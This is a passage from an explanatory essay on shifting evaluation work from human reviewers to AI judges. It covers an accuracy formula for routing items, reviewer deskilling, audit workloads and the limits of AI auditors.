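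Agreement among several judges can also hide a mistake. Ba and colleagues describe an item on which every judge on the panel chose the same answer and people had preferred the other. Their method marked the item for review because the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to how the researchers presented it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, train a program to predict which of ten AI judges will agree with human experts on a given text, from features such as its length, vocabulary and topic. They use the predictions to choose a panel for each text, but a team could also send a text to a person when the program predicts that every judge will do badly.

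Sending items to people helps only while people judge those items better than the AI does:

overall accuracy = (share the AI keeps × its accuracy on them) + (share sent to people × their accuracy on them)

Suppose an AI judges 70% of items and is right on 96% of them, while people judge the other 30% and are right on 90% of those. Overall accuracy is 94.2%. If the AI would have been right on 80% of the items it sent to people, human review added 3 points. But if a later version would be right on 95% of them, human review lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Teams should therefore keep measuring both the AI and the people on the items people judge.

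### Reviewers lose skill

People may also become less accurate as they hand work over. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the doctors began using AI to spot growths in other colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The doctors were also looking for growths themselves, which is a somewhat different skill from checking an AI's verdict.

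If staged handover leaves people with only the hard cases, new staff lose the easy ones they usually learn on. *VeriWeave Govern* says that reviewers who receive too many low-risk cases may approve them mechanically. An audit sample can help with both problems if reviewers judge each item before they see the AI's verdict, because they then practise on ordinary cases and can compare their answers afterwards. A company that plans to take work back from the AI after a failure also has to keep enough trained staff to do it.

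### How small does the human share get?

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI in scientific research, concludes that the most reliable arrangement is for AI to assist while people keep control. It cites a randomised study at a 2025 machine-learning conference, in which AI feedback on human reviewers' reports improved them in 89% of cases without affecting how many papers the conference accepted. But its argument depends partly on the weaknesses of current systems, so it may not hold for better ones.

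The opposite view is that the human share will shrink towards zero. Audit numbers partly support this, because the number of audits a team needs hardly depends on how many items the evaluator handles. Three thousand audits are 10% of 30,000 acceptances but 0.01% of 30 million.

Auditing even a tiny share of judgments can be a lot of work, since each new version and each new kind of input needs its own set of audits. A company with 20 kinds of item and four model versions a year would need 240,000 audits a year. At 15 minutes each, that is full-time work for about 35 people. Running versions side by side would reduce the work, but the company would still be tempted to skip audits.

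AI evaluators could do some of the auditing, and planting faults for them to find would show how well they do it. But they may overlook the same faults as the evaluator they are checking. People therefore need to audit at least a sample of the AI auditors' work, even if they see only a very small fraction of all items.

Rare, high-stakes verdicts are also hard to hand over because they provide too little evidence of how well an AI decides. A company that makes six release decisions a year would need 500 years to collect 3,000 of them. Executives have no such record either, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that they decide better than an AI would. But some reasons for keeping verdicts with people, such as accountability and consent, don't depend on accuracy.
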